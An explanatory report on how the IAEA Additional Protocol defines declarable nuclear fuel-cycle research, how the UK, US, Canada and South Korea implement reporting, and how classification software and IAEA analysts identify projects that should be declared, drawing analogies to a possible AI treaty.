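The protocol's Annex I lists kinds of manufacturing, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and its Annex II lists the equipment and materials that states must report exporting. These lists are more precise than the definition of research, but they go out of date sooner. A list of AI techniques would probably go out of date even sooner.

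The negotiators expected this and argued at length about who could change the lists. The Secretariat's first draft let the Board do this alone. Belgium could not accept that because it did not always have a seat on the Board. Spain and Mexico wanted the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, to approve changes as well. Egypt, Germany and others wanted a change to apply to a state only if that state agreed, although Germany later said that this would be too cumbersome and would leave different states with different lists. Belgium then suggested a committee of experts that any member state could join.

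Rosenthal and colleagues describe the resulting procedure, in which the Board can amend either annex on the advice of an expert group open to all member states. The change binds every state with an Additional Protocol four months later. The definitions can't be amended this way. To change Article 18.a for states that already have a protocol, the IAEA would have to amend each state's protocol separately, and states that accepted the change would then have a different definition from those that refused it.

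Even the simpler procedure has gone unused. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, found that the Board had never amended the annexes in the 25 years since approving them. In 2005 the Board set up a committee on strengthening safeguards, which considered a proposal to look at updating the annexes. The committee met six times in its two-year term and did not agree on a single recommendation. Mayhew notes that many people saw it as more political than technical.

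The lists still appear to be unchanged. The only revisions listed on the web page for the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* are corrections from October and December 1998.

Mayhew describes several technologies that the annexes miss, including the electrorefiner, which uses an electric current to recover metals from used nuclear fuel. Under the broader definition in Article 18.a, research on electrorefining used fuel counts as reprocessing, so a state must declare it if there is a state link. But a company could export an electrorefiner without the export appearing in the state's report on exports.

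The definition of research may also be out of date for two of Mayhew's other examples. In an accelerator-driven system, a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a reactor core that cannot sustain a chain reaction without them. The neutrons can also turn uranium into plutonium. The draft of May 1996 covered research on sufficiently powerful accelerators, but the final text doesn't. A state could argue that the core is neither a "reactor" nor a "critical facility" because it never sustains a chain reaction on its own. The opposing argument is that the core is a reactor in the ordinary sense of the word, because it contains nuclear fuel, produces heat from fission and needs most of the same engineering as other reactors.

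Breeding blankets, the layers around a fusion device that absorb neutrons, raise a similar question. A blanket normally turns lithium into tritium, a form of hydrogen that the device burns as fuel, but it would produce plutonium if the operator put uranium in it. Engineers can develop much of the blanket without any uranium. Whether a fusion device is a "reactor" under Article 18.a depends on whether the word has its everyday meaning or a narrower one, which the other six areas might suggest because they all concern uranium, thorium or plutonium.

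The IAEA can deal with some of this by revising its guidelines, as it did in 2004, without any parliament having to ratify the changes. It could advise states to treat accelerator-driven systems as reactors, as it advised them to treat used-fuel disposal as reactor research. But a state that disagreed could cite the treaty and leave the work out of its declaration.

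## How have states applied the definition?

The Additional Protocol binds governments, so each government needs its own law or regulation to make researchers report what they do in their laboratories. The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada have copied the definition in Article 18.a into their guidance or regulations almost word for word. But a project that a university must report in one of these countries may not be reportable in another. Some differences arise because the nuclear-weapon states could choose which treaty measures to accept. Others arise because officials interpret the definition differently or because national laws go further than the treaty.

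### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the NPT doesn't oblige it to accept safeguards. During the negotiations, the British government offered to accept the measures that would help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in countries without nuclear weapons or would improve its inspections at selected British facilities. The British version of Article 2.a.(i) therefore covers only research "for or in co-operation with or otherwise relevant to" a country without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 provides the legal powers, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025) explain what to report.

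The British declaration mainly helps the IAEA check on other countries. If Britain declares a university's work on laser enrichment with a laboratory in a country that has no nuclear weapons, and that country's own declaration omits the project, the IAEA has a reason to ask about it.

The phrase "otherwise relevant to" is hard to limit. A British improvement in reactor fuel could help any country that runs the same type of reactor, so a broad reading would cover much of the domestic research that the clause seems to exclude. The regulator asks operators to name the foreign organisation they are working with, which suggests that it mostly has joint projects in mind.

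The British clause is broader than the model in another respect. It omits the words "not involving nuclear material", so operators must report relevant research whether or not it uses such material. They must state whether it does and, if so, roughly how much. The likely reason is that the IAEA doesn't routinely inspect all the nuclear material in Britain, so other reports wouldn't necessarily cover this work.

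The regulator reads the link to the state broadly. In its reading, government funding includes money from research councils, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (the public body that cleans up old nuclear sites), the enrichment company Urenco and the European Commission. Any relevant work on a site the regulator has licensed is also reportable, because the regulator treats the licence as indirect authorization. This stretches the treaty's phrase "specifically authorized", since a site licence allows a company to run a nuclear site but doesn't approve a particular research project.

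The regulator uses the IAEA's two-question test to separate basic from declarable research, but it words the second question in two ways. One version requires the application to be "directly related" to a listed nuclear process, and the other requires only that it be "related". A chemist whose new alloy might one day be useful in a centrifuge could answer no to the first version and yes to the second.

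The regulator also lists kinds of work that operators must report if there is a link to a country without nuclear weapons:

- research with nuclear material, or with materials that simulate it;
- research with complete items of the equipment in Annex II, the protocol's export list;
- computer modelling relevant to the processes in Article 18.a;
- applied research on developing a process, if the intended end use is nuclear.

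The first two kinds are easier to identify than most fuel-cycle research because identifying them depends less on what the researchers intend. An official can see whether a team is pumping a stand-in for plutonium solution through a column, or whether it has a complete machine for chopping up used fuel. But Annex II is out of date. It omits the electrorefiner, for example, so a team working on one would have to rely on the general definition.

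The fourth kind brings back the test of nuclear purpose that the negotiators left out of the treaty. The British regulator uses the same two examples as the Secretariat's 1996 outline.

Its examples of neutron measurement are harder to reconcile with the treaty. In an active neutron measurement, a device fires neutrons at an object and detects the response. The regulator exempts research on measuring non-nuclear material this way. But its sample project description is for an active neutron technique that measures the plutonium in canisters of high-level waste that a plant has turned into glass. The instruments could be very similar, so the exemption depends on what the researchers plan to measure. A strict reader might also object that measuring a finished canister isn't "processing" waste.

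For private research, the Office for Nuclear Regulation relies on regulations from 2004. It explains that the government probably knows only some of the people whose information it needs, so the regulations require the others to come forward. They cover private work on enrichment, reprocessing and the listed kinds of waste processing, including studies done entirely on paper or on a computer, but again only if the work has a link to a country without nuclear weapons. By 15 January of the year after the work starts, the researchers must send their name and address and say what the work is and where it is done. The regulator then writes to ask for details.

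The British government has met its duty to make "every reasonable effort" on private research by making failure to report such research a breach of its regulations.

### The United States

The United States signed its protocol in 1998, but the Senate did not consent until 2004 and the law to carry it out followed in 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008). The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, collects reports from companies and universities.

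The United States accepted every measure in the model, but its National Security Exclusion lets it withhold anything that would give the IAEA access to activities, locations or information of "direct national security significance". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the US government decides when the exclusion applies. The Commerce regulations cover only "civil" research, a word that the model clause doesn't contain. Research on submarine reactors, for example, would presumably not be declared. If an AI treaty had the same exclusion, a government could leave a whole military AI laboratory out of its declaration.

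The current US rule, *Reporting requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), follows the treaty's division between state-linked and private research. Organisations that do civil fuel-cycle research without nuclear material report state-linked work in any of the seven areas on Form AP-3, and private work in the treaty's three sensitive areas on Form AP-4. As in Britain, private researchers must report their work, although the treaty requires the government only to make an effort to declare it.

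The rule also legally requires American laboratories to report research on the safe operation of equipment for a fuel-cycle activity. The IAEA had dealt with this question only in non-binding guidance. But the same sentence of the rule exempts research on improved maintenance, so it doesn't settle how to treat research that fits both descriptions, such as the crack sensor that becomes part of a reactor's shutdown system.

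Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Locations*, which contains the instructions for the forms, reportable work includes technology development, safety studies and computer modelling that "extend knowledge" from basic science into a fuel-cycle application. This test differs slightly from the IAEA's application question because it concerns what the researchers are doing, which is applying existing science to a nuclear process. It probably exempts a chemist who studies a new solvent purely to understand the mechanism, a case the IAEA's guidelines leave open.

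The researcher must also tick one of seven boxes for the project's level: theoretical analysis, experimental, conceptual design, proof of concept, feasibility study, demonstration or prototype. Theoretical research is exempt, so "theoretical analysis" presumably means theory applied to a particular nuclear process, such as a calculation of how well a proposed centrifuge would perform. A physicist who reads only the exemption might not realize the form covers such work. Form AP-3 also has a box for installations that manage used fuel. These aren't among the seven areas in Article 18.a, but the box fits the IAEA's view that research on "reactors" includes used fuel.

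The forms require detailed locations, including coordinates, buildings and room numbers, but only a brief description of the research and its objective. Before the rules took effect, the bureau estimated that about 129 respondents would spend a total of 3,357 hours a year on the forms, at a total cost of $139,142, or about 26 hours and $1,080 each. The respondents include uranium mines and equipment manufacturers as well as laboratories, so fewer organisations would report research.

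Much American nuclear research falls outside these rules. Companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the same forms but report under that agency's regulations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*. The rules also don't apply at locations belonging to the Departments of Energy, Defense and State or the Central Intelligence Agency. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, where the government does much of its nuclear research. The government can still include that work in its declaration, since the Energy and Defense departments have their own rules.

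Just before the first reports were due, the bureau issued a bulletin, *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), that listed colleges and universities among the organisations that had to report. Anyone unsure whether the rules apply to them can write to the bureau for an "activity determination", under a procedure in the eCFR's *Assistance in determining your obligations*. This helps only researchers who already suspect that the rules might apply.

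### Canada

Canada warned in 1996 that it would have difficulty providing the research information. Its reporting duty has since expanded in stages and is now one of the widest.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's 2018 regulatory document, *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy*, required "all licensees" to report by 15 March each year. This left a gap for the research covered by Article 2.a.(i), because a university team that writes reactor software or spins empty centrifuge rotors has no nuclear material and so may not need a licence. In a handout for researchers, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2020) told research institutions that they must report fuel-cycle research by 1 March, without mentioning whether they held a licence.

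The Canada Gazette (2024), the government's official journal, then published a proposal to extend the duty to "any person" engaged in this research. The regulator said that Canada's regulations were out of line with its international agreements, which made its commitments harder to keep. The final *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (Canada Gazette, 2025) now require "every person" who conducts fuel-cycle research to report the work and its location by 15 March, keep supporting records, and submit to checks by both the Commission and the IAEA.

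The new regulation doesn't separate state-linked from private research or limit private reports to three areas. A company that develops a new reactor entirely with its own money would seem to have to report it to the Commission, although the treaty doesn't require Canada to declare private reactor research. The regulation applies to research "in accordance with the safeguards agreement", and a company's lawyers might argue that these words carry over the treaty's limits. If those limits don't apply, the Canadian approach has a practical advantage, because researchers only need to decide whether their work is fuel-cycle research, and the regulator can work out whether the state is involved.

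Canada has also added to the definition. In its 2018 document, reprocessing includes "the selective separation of elements from nuclear fuel, or from irradiated targets", while the IAEA's guidelines exempt the recovery of a medical radioisotope from a target that has been in a reactor. The Canadian document does exempt medical research, so a project to develop a better way to extract a medical isotope could fall under both the reprocessing definition and the exemption, and a researcher can't tell from the text which prevails.

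The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission may clear this up in the second version of the document. It consulted on that version between February and April 2026, according to its website.

### South Korea

In South Korea, Article 98 of the Nuclear Safety Act requires researchers to report government-funded fuel-cycle research. *A Study on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Obligations of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Research* (Yang, Lee and Shin, 2018) found no procedure for determining whether a government project was related to the fuel cycle, so researchers had to work it out for themselves. Yang, Lee and Shin, of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, the government's specialist body on the subject, thought that many researchers could easily break the law without knowing it.

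The problem is worst for research without nuclear material. If a team uses special nuclear material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, the national accounting system handles the reporting. Otherwise, nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the research should be declared. A materials scientist with a government grant would have to know that Article 98 exists, learn what counts as fuel-cycle research, and decide whether the project fits the definition.

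Yang and two colleagues recommended briefings and brochures, and pointed to an existing review that could catch more projects. South Korea can designate government research on sensitive technology as a "security project", which requires measures to stop the results leaking. Specialists can assess whether a project is relevant, but only if somebody asks them to. Yang and colleagues wanted the procedure to be mandatory, which seems a better remedy than brochures because it wouldn't depend on each scientist knowing the law.

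The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has a computer system that takes the list of projects from the institute's management database and alerts every project manager to the declaration. In a typical year the system sorts more than 900 projects into reportable and exempt, according to *The operational strategies of KAERI's IAEA Additional Protocol system* (Jung, Lee and Kim, 2024). It also links each project to the buildings where the work is done, because the institute has to describe its buildings to the IAEA as well. The institute's report is due by the end of March.

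Starting from a full list means that someone decides whether each project is exempt. If a manager wrongly marks a project as exempt, a safeguards specialist can find the entry and correct it. Without such a list, a university scientist who has never heard of Article 98 leaves no entry to correct.

But the project managers still make the decision, which Jung and colleagues call the system's only drawback. They know their own research best but are unlikely to be experts on Article 18.a, and reporting a project means extra work. The institute provides training and repeated alerts, and its staff hope that software will eventually check the classifications. The judgments are difficult enough that Korean researchers have studied how consistently people make them. An AI company that had to declare its research would have to sort its projects in a similar way, and more of them would probably start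 and finish within the year.

### Where the differences come from

| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 and regulations of 2004 | Implementation Act of 2006 and Commerce regulations | Nuclear safety regulations, as amended in 2025 | Nuclear Safety Act, Article 98 |
| Research covered | Linked to a country without nuclear weapons; private work in three areas | Civil; private work in three areas | All fuel-cycle research, with no separate rule for private work | Government-funded |
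| Annual deadline for researchers | End of February | 31 January | 15 March | End of March (KAERI) |

Suppose a university engineer uses a government grant to develop a better way of cooling a reactor after it loses its coolant, with no nuclear material and no foreign partner. In the United States, the university must fill in Form AP-3. In Canada, it must report to the Commission. In South Korea, the engineer must report under Article 98 but may not realise it. In Britain, the university can probably leave the project out because it has no link to a country without nuclear weapons, but it must report the project if a Japanese university joins. This difference comes from the text of the British treaty.

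If a reactor company funds the same work itself, it doesn't have to report it in the United States, because private reactor research isn't in the three sensitive areas. This exemption also follows from the treaty. In Canada, the company would apparently still have to report the work, because Canada chose to require more than the treaty does.

Other differences come from interpretation. The treaty doesn't mention research councils, site licences, irradiated targets or the safe operation of equipment. Officials decided how each fitted the definition, and officials elsewhere could reasonably have decided otherwise. Most of these choices make the declaration longer, which takes researchers some time but is unlikely to cause trouble with the IAEA.

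When states read the definition differently, the IAEA has trouble comparing their declarations. Suppose a Canadian laboratory and a partner abroad work together on separating elements from irradiated targets. Canada declares the project as reprocessing research, but the partner's government leaves it out because it considers the project medical research. The two declarations don't match, although neither government has hidden anything. An IAEA analyst would see the same mismatch if the partner's government were hiding a reprocessing programme, and would have to ask questions to tell the two cases apart.

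## Do experts agree on which projects count?

South Korean researchers have measured how consistently people recognise fuel-cycle research, which few others seem to have tried. Their expert panels agreed easily about projects that clearly had nothing to do with the fuel cycle but less about those that did, and no project in the published results got every vote. Software trained on experts' judgments scored well in tests but would probably raise many false alarms on a real list of projects.

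### How the panels voted

The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) often struggles to find every nuclear research project in the country and to decide which ones are fuel-cycle research. In *Classification of Nuclear Fuel Cycle-Related R&D Activities using Content Validity Verification*, Lee, Kim and Ahn (2023) tried using a vote to decide which projects qualify.

The projects came from a national database of government-funded research, so their link to the state was clear. A search for words such as "nuclear" and "uranium" left 495 projects from 2020 and 430 from 2021, after duplicates and medical projects were removed. Thirty experts rated the first list and 35 rated the second. The experts were safeguards inspectors, researchers and professors. They read each project's title and summary and rated on a five-point scale whether its topic was related to the nuclear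 fuel cycle.

The researchers then calculated a content validity ratio for each project, a measure from the 1970s for deciding which questions belong in a test. If *n* members of a panel of *N* count the project as related, the ratio is:

(*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2)

The ratio is −1 if nobody counts the project, 0 if exactly half the panel does, and 1 if everybody does. With 30 experts, the cut-off was 0.33, which takes 20 votes because (20 − 15) ÷ 15 = 0.33. Nineteen votes give only 0.27. With 35 experts, the cut-off was 0.31, which takes 23 votes. These cut-offs are meant to rule out results a panel might reach by chance. If 30 people each tossed a coin, 20 or more would get heads only about 5% of the time.

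The first panel selected 29 of its 495 projects and the second selected 53 of its 430. This table shows some of the highest and lowest scores, with the votes calculated from the ratios.

| Project | Votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide reduction, a step in recovering metals from used fuel | 28 of 30 | 0.87 |
| Fuel and core for an advanced small reactor | 32 of 35 | 0.83 |
| Fuel design for an advanced research reactor | 27 of 30 | 0.80 |
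| Fuel-cycle analyses for an accelerator-driven system and a small thorium reactor | 26 of 30 | 0.73 |
| Biological effects of low-dose radiation | 1 of 35 | −0.94 |
| Hosting international meetings on nuclear cooperation | 1 of 35 | −0.94 |
| Organic semiconductor molecules | 0 of 30 | −1.00 |

The low scores fit the IAEA's guidance on the subjects both cover. For example, only one expert in 35 counted the study of low-dose radiation, which the IAEA exempts.

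### What one person would miss

The agreement on relevant projects was weaker than it looks. Three of the 30 experts didn't count designing fuel for a research reactor as related, and the next year four of 35 didn't count a project with nearly the same title. This is about as clear a case as the protocol offers, since both fuel fabrication and reactors are on its list.

These few dissenters matter because in practice one person often decides, as project managers do at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The ten highest-scoring projects on the first list received 257 of a possible 300 votes, and the other 19 that the panel selected must each have received between 20 and 24. A panel member picked at random would therefore have chosen, on average, roughly 21 to 24 of the panel's 29 projects and missed five to eight. The same person would also have chosen some projects that the panel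 rejected, but Lee and colleagues published only the ten highest and ten lowest scores for each year, so there is no way to tell how many.

The length of the list also depends on the cut-off. A project with 19 votes out of 30 would fail, although nearly two-thirds of the panel thought it was related. The researchers used only the ratio to choose projects, but they also calculated a stricter measure, the content validity index, which is the share of the panel that votes for a project. Its cut-off is 0.78, or 24 of 30 votes, so it would have removed every project with 20 to 23. A government that worried mainly about leaving something out would want a lower cut-off than either, and a specialist to check the projects that passed.

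The share of projects selected doubled between the lists, from 6% to 12%. Korean research may have changed, or the second panel may have applied a looser standard. The study can't separate these explanations because the panel and the list both changed.

### The question put to the panels

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong about the law. The panels judged whether a topic was "related to the nuclear fuel cycle", a looser test than the treaty's "specifically related". The experts' instructions didn't mention the IAEA's two-question test, and a title and summary might not show a project's intended application. The experts also didn't have to check whether a project used nuclear material, although projects that do are outside Article 2.a.(i).

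The accelerator-driven system shows the difference. Twenty-six of the 30 experts counted that project as related, and it plainly is about the fuel cycle. But the vote doesn't settle whether such a system is a "reactor" under Article 18.a. (South Korea would probably have to declare the project anyway because it also covers an ordinary small reactor.)

The researchers also removed some of the hardest cases before the panel voted. Leaving out medical projects excluded most work on separating medical isotopes from irradiated targets, where the IAEA's and Canada's guidance differ. Their keyword search would also miss a project on a new centrifuge alloy if its summary described the alloy only as corrosion-resistant. A panel that had to classify these projects would probably have disagreed more.

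### Software that learns from experts

KINAC staff had been searching the same database themselves, and they were bound to miss fuel-cycle research in fields outside nuclear engineering. Extending the search to those fields by hand would have taken too many people. *Development of Collection and Analysis System for Implementation of IAEA Additional Protocols* (Kim and Shin, 2020) describes software that downloads papers from journal websites and Google Scholar, follows up their references, picks out the fuel-cycle research and prints a reporting form.

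The software uses four machine-learning methods (naive Bayes, support vector machines, XGBoost and an LSTM neural network), which learn from papers labelled by experts. Kim and Shin tested 12 arrangements of these methods, alone and in combination. They measured **recall**, the share of relevant papers that the software finds, and **precision**, the share of its flags that are correct. They weighted recall four times as heavily as precision because they most wanted to avoid missing a relevant paper.

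The broadest rule flagged a paper if any of the four methods did, and had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.79. Leaving out naive Bayes and requiring two of the other three methods to agree gave the best precision, 0.89, but lowered recall to 0.88.

These scores measure how well the software reproduces the experts' labels, but Kim and Shin found that those labels "varied from person to person" because experts interpreted the criteria differently. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore come from disagreement among the experts who trained it.

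Kim and Shin suspect that unclear criteria also explain why software did worse when it had no labels and grouped papers by similarity. Han, Park and colleagues (2019) had tried this for the same KINAC project in *Classification of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Related Documents*, using 300 fuel-cycle papers and 300 others. The software put 284 of the fuel-cycle papers in the right group, but it also put 172 of the others there.

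They also trained the LSTM on labeled papers to separate fuel-cycle papers from other nuclear papers. It was right every time with a set of 600 papers, but only 76.7% of the time with a set of 3,000, when guessing would have scored 50%. More examples usually help such software. The researchers suspected that the larger set covered too wide a range of subjects.

The results depended heavily on the type of paper used for comparison. *Evaluation of Proper Hyperparameters in Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Han, Ha and Park, used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In its largest sets, XGBoost scored 0.999 when the other papers had nothing to do with nuclear science and 0.818 when they were all nuclear papers. The software could easily recognise nuclear research, but it was much worse at separating nuclear research that has to be declared from nuclear research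 that doesn't.

Lee, Song and Yang of KAIST, a South Korean university, used more than the wording of papers to classify them. In *Nuclear fuel cycle-related R&D classification for implementing the IAEA's additional protocol* (2021), they linked papers that shared authors or references and compared the network with a copy whose links they had shuffled at random. Papers on the same topic clustered together in the real network, so a paper's authors and references are useful evidence of its subject. Combined classifiers that used author lists had particularly high recall.

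This would help KINAC find fuel-cycle research in unexpected journals, since a reactor specialist may publish in a chemistry journal with their usual colleagues. But author lists identify people rather than projects, so if the specialist moved to medical isotopes, the software might keep flagging the new papers. It would also have little data on a newcomer who had published nothing.

### Why most flags could be wrong

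The software's precision depends on what share of the papers are relevant. Kim and Shin don't report the share in their test, but the two studies by Han and colleagues, from the same project, used sets in which half the papers were about the fuel cycle. In KINAC's first list of projects, the panel selected only 29 of 495. A classifier tested on a set that is half relevant can be much less precise on a list like KINAC's.

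The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies. It assumes that half of Kim and Shin's test papers were relevant, that the panel's 29 projects were the right ones, and that the software would make errors on projects at the same rate as on papers.

In a test set of 1,000 papers, 500 of them relevant, a recall of 0.95 means that the widest net finds 476 of the relevant papers. Its precision of 0.79 means that 79% of its flags are correct, so it raises about 601 flags, of which 125 are wrong. Those 125 are 25% of the irrelevant papers.

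At these rates, the software would flag about 28 of the 29 relevant projects among the 495, along with about 116 (25%) of the other 466. Only about one in five of its 144 flags would be right.

| Rule for flagging | Test precision | Test recall | Relevant projects found, of 29 | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four methods | 0.79 | 0.95 | 28 | 116 | 19% |
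| At least two of the four | 0.86 | 0.92 | 27 | 72 | 27% |
| At least two of three, without naive Bayes | 0.89 | 0.88 | 25 | 51 | 33% |

The broadest way of flagging projects would still be useful, because a specialist could read 144 summaries instead of 495 and would probably miss only one or two relevant projects. But if the government sent the flagged list straight to the IAEA, most of the projects on it would not belong in the declaration.

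The real result could be better, because KINAC's list included projects on semiconductors and fuel cells, which software can easily distinguish from nuclear work, or worse, because the software was trained on whole papers or abstracts and would have to classify short project summaries. The same calculation would apply to an AI company that used software to find a few declarable projects among thousands of experiments.

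### Newer tools

In *NukeLM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues tested a language model on a more realistic mix. They trained a general model further on abstracts from a United States Department of Energy database, then taught it to recognise fuel-cycle papers. Only about 12% of the nearly 200,000 papers in this last stage were relevant. The model found 80% of the relevant papers, and 83% of the papers it flagged were relevant. If it made errors at the same rate on KINAC's first list, it would find about 23 of the 29 projects and wrongly flag only about ten others.

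That looks much better than the Korean software's result, but the task was different. Burke and colleagues took their labels from the database's subject categories and counted all of nuclear physics as part of the fuel cycle, including the basic research that Article 18.a exempts. The model learned to predict how the database categorizes papers, which is probably easier than learning a legal definition that experts interpret differently.

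General-purpose chatbots have had less testing on this kind of work. In *KoBERT-Based Multi-Class Text Classification Applied to Act on Protective Action Guidelines*, Lee, Kim and colleagues used language models to match texts to clauses of a Korean law on natural radiation. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right 82% of the time, but its recall averaged across the clauses was 0.09. Its accuracy looked high because most texts matched no clause. A small Korean model trained for the task had the same accuracy but a recall of 0.45. This was a different law, and much stronger models are now available, so the result is weak evidence about how well a current model would apply Article 18.a.

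The IAEA has built prototypes that rank documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The report gives no error rates for the prototypes. IAEA experts still check open-source information before using it, and Parada and colleagues warn that language models can give incorrect answers.

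Most of these tools classify a paper by its subject, but whether a state must declare a project often depends on its purpose. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) tried to infer that purpose. As a proof of concept, they used 29,196 publication records related to a civil nuclear technology, treated each researcher's publications as a series of steps, and estimated which technology the steps were leading towards. This kind of evidence could help an official apply the two-question test, because a run of papers may reveal an application that no single summary mentions. But the method works only if researchers publish, and a team that wanted to hide its work could stop publishing.

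## How does the IAEA check research declarations?

A research declaration lists nothing that an inspector can weigh or seal, so the IAEA checks it mainly by comparing it with other information. If something doesn't fit, the IAEA asks the state to explain, and if the explanation is unconvincing, it can ask to visit the laboratory. Its analysts have used such comparisons to find projects missing from South Korea's declarations. They would have much more trouble detecting a few people working discreetly on computers.

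### From a mismatch to a visit

Under the IAEA's guidelines, analysts check whether a declaration is consistent with itself, with the state's other declarations and with everything else they know. Suppose Ruritania, the guidelines' imaginary country, declares no research on reprocessing. A Ruritanian state university then publishes a paper on a centrifugal contactor that its engineers tested with harmless stand-in chemicals, and the authors thank a government ministry for a grant. One author works in Uratopia, which has listed the collaboration in its own declaration. A third country reports exporting solvent extractors for reprocessing to Ruritania, and the IAEA can ask Ruritania to confirm the delivery. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that Ruritania left something out of its declaration.

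If Ruritania had declared the project but described it vaguely, the IAEA would ask for more detail under Article 2.c. That article requires a state to clarify anything it has declared, as far as the answer is relevant to safeguards, but sets no deadline for the reply. Article 4.d covers missing or contradictory entries. It requires the IAEA to let the state explain before asking for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. The IAEA may not draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to explain.

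Ruritania might answer that the contactor is for purifying medical isotopes, in which case it had no duty to declare the work. Or it might admit that the ministry forgot about the project and send a correction, which a state can do at any time. If the answer isn't convincing, the IAEA can ask for complementary access, a visit under the Additional Protocol.

Governments disagreed during the negotiations about when the IAEA could ask for a visit. Japan, Brazil and Egypt wanted to allow visits only to settle a specific question. Australia, Sweden and others replied that inspectors also needed to look around nuclear sites when nothing seemed wrong, because Iraq had hidden its programme at such a site. The committee settled on different rules for different places.

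| | Any place on a nuclear site (Article 5.a) | Declared research laboratory elsewhere (Article 5.b) | Place chosen by the IAEA that the state hasn't declared (Article 5.c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason needed | None beyond checking for undeclared nuclear activity | A question or inconsistency | A question or inconsistency |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours, or normally 2 hours if inspectors are already at the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
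| What inspectors may do first | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | Take environmental samples |
| If the state can't give access | No alternative | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means |

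The IAEA therefore can't visit a declared university laboratory just to check whether the declaration is true. The protocol also bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

The rules work better for uranium than for research. At an undeclared workshop, inspectors must start with environmental samples, which can't reveal empty centrifuge rotors. They may look around only if the results don't settle the question. The analysis may take weeks or longer, and the engineers could move the rotors in the meantime. Inspectors have a stronger right to look inside a workshop if the state has declared it.

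Even in a declared laboratory, the list of what inspectors may do doesn't include interviewing scientists or reading their notebooks and computer files. The IAEA can use other "objective measures" only with its Board's approval and after consulting the state. In September 2005 its staff asked Iran for access to individuals, documents about purchases and research locations, and acknowledged that this went beyond the formal requirements of the Additional Protocol. Interviews and notebooks are probably the best evidence of why a team is doing its research, since a pair of lasers may look much the same whether the team plans to separate uranium or a harmless metal.

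The protocol doesn't define the "other means" that a state may offer instead of access to a declared laboratory. Photographs, purchase records or a meeting with the scientists at a ministry could serve. A state can also admit inspectors under managed access, which protects sensitive information. The IAEA asks states to say in advance where they expect to need this. A state that wants to dispel suspicion may also invite inspectors to places they have no right to enter.

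### What the analysts read

The IAEA draws on what states declare, what its inspectors find, and other information such as publications, satellite images and tips from governments. In *Extracting the Signal from the Noise* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues, 2023), IAEA staff describe using language-processing software because there is now so much of this material. Parada and colleagues explain that a program called the Open-Source Information System continuously gathers web pages, and analysts review and tag them and add the useful ones to a library.

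Analysts also search scientific publications directly and compare the results with the state's declaration. Parada and colleagues note that these searches depend on the exact terms used. A search for "centrifugal contactor" could miss a paper that uses the term "annular extractor" for the same machine.

Links between researchers can help the IAEA check a state's declarations. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes IAEA trials of Palantir, a program that displays connections in large sets of data. The trials used records from three collections of scientific literature and from the European Patent Office. The aim was to work out what technology a state had, map who worked with whom at home and abroad, and compare the results with the state's declarations. Schuler later explained that the analysts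 extracted details such as each paper's author, title and affiliation and looked for clusters (Tabirian, 2015, *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*). If four of a paper's five authors had worked on reprocessing, an analyst would have a reason to read it even if the title mentioned only solvents.

El Gebaly and colleagues value patents because inventors often file them before publishing anything else. But patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, which reduces this advantage. A centrifuge patent would still give early notice after that delay, but an AI method could be out of date by then.

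Parada and colleagues report that the IAEA is also interested in software that would match common research across collaborating states. This would automate the comparison between Ruritania and Uratopia, but only if both countries had declared the project or their scientists had published something about it.

Trade records cover some work that scientists don't write about. *Tools for trade analysis and open source information monitoring for nonproliferation*, from the European Commission's research centre, lists trade data among the open sources that the IAEA uses. The IAEA also acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, but these are less helpful for checking research. For example, they would show little of a team's work testing rotors in an existing building.

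Other governments also send the IAEA information, and Parada and colleagues note that some investigations of undeclared nuclear activity began this way. The IAEA assesses this information itself before using it.

The IAEA plans to use more automation. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists an artificial-intelligence programme, SGAi, and a platform for combining its data, SGLake, among the agency's strategic initiatives. It also lists advanced analytical tools among the 17 capabilities for which the IAEA most needs outside support. The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions.

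### The projects South Korea missed

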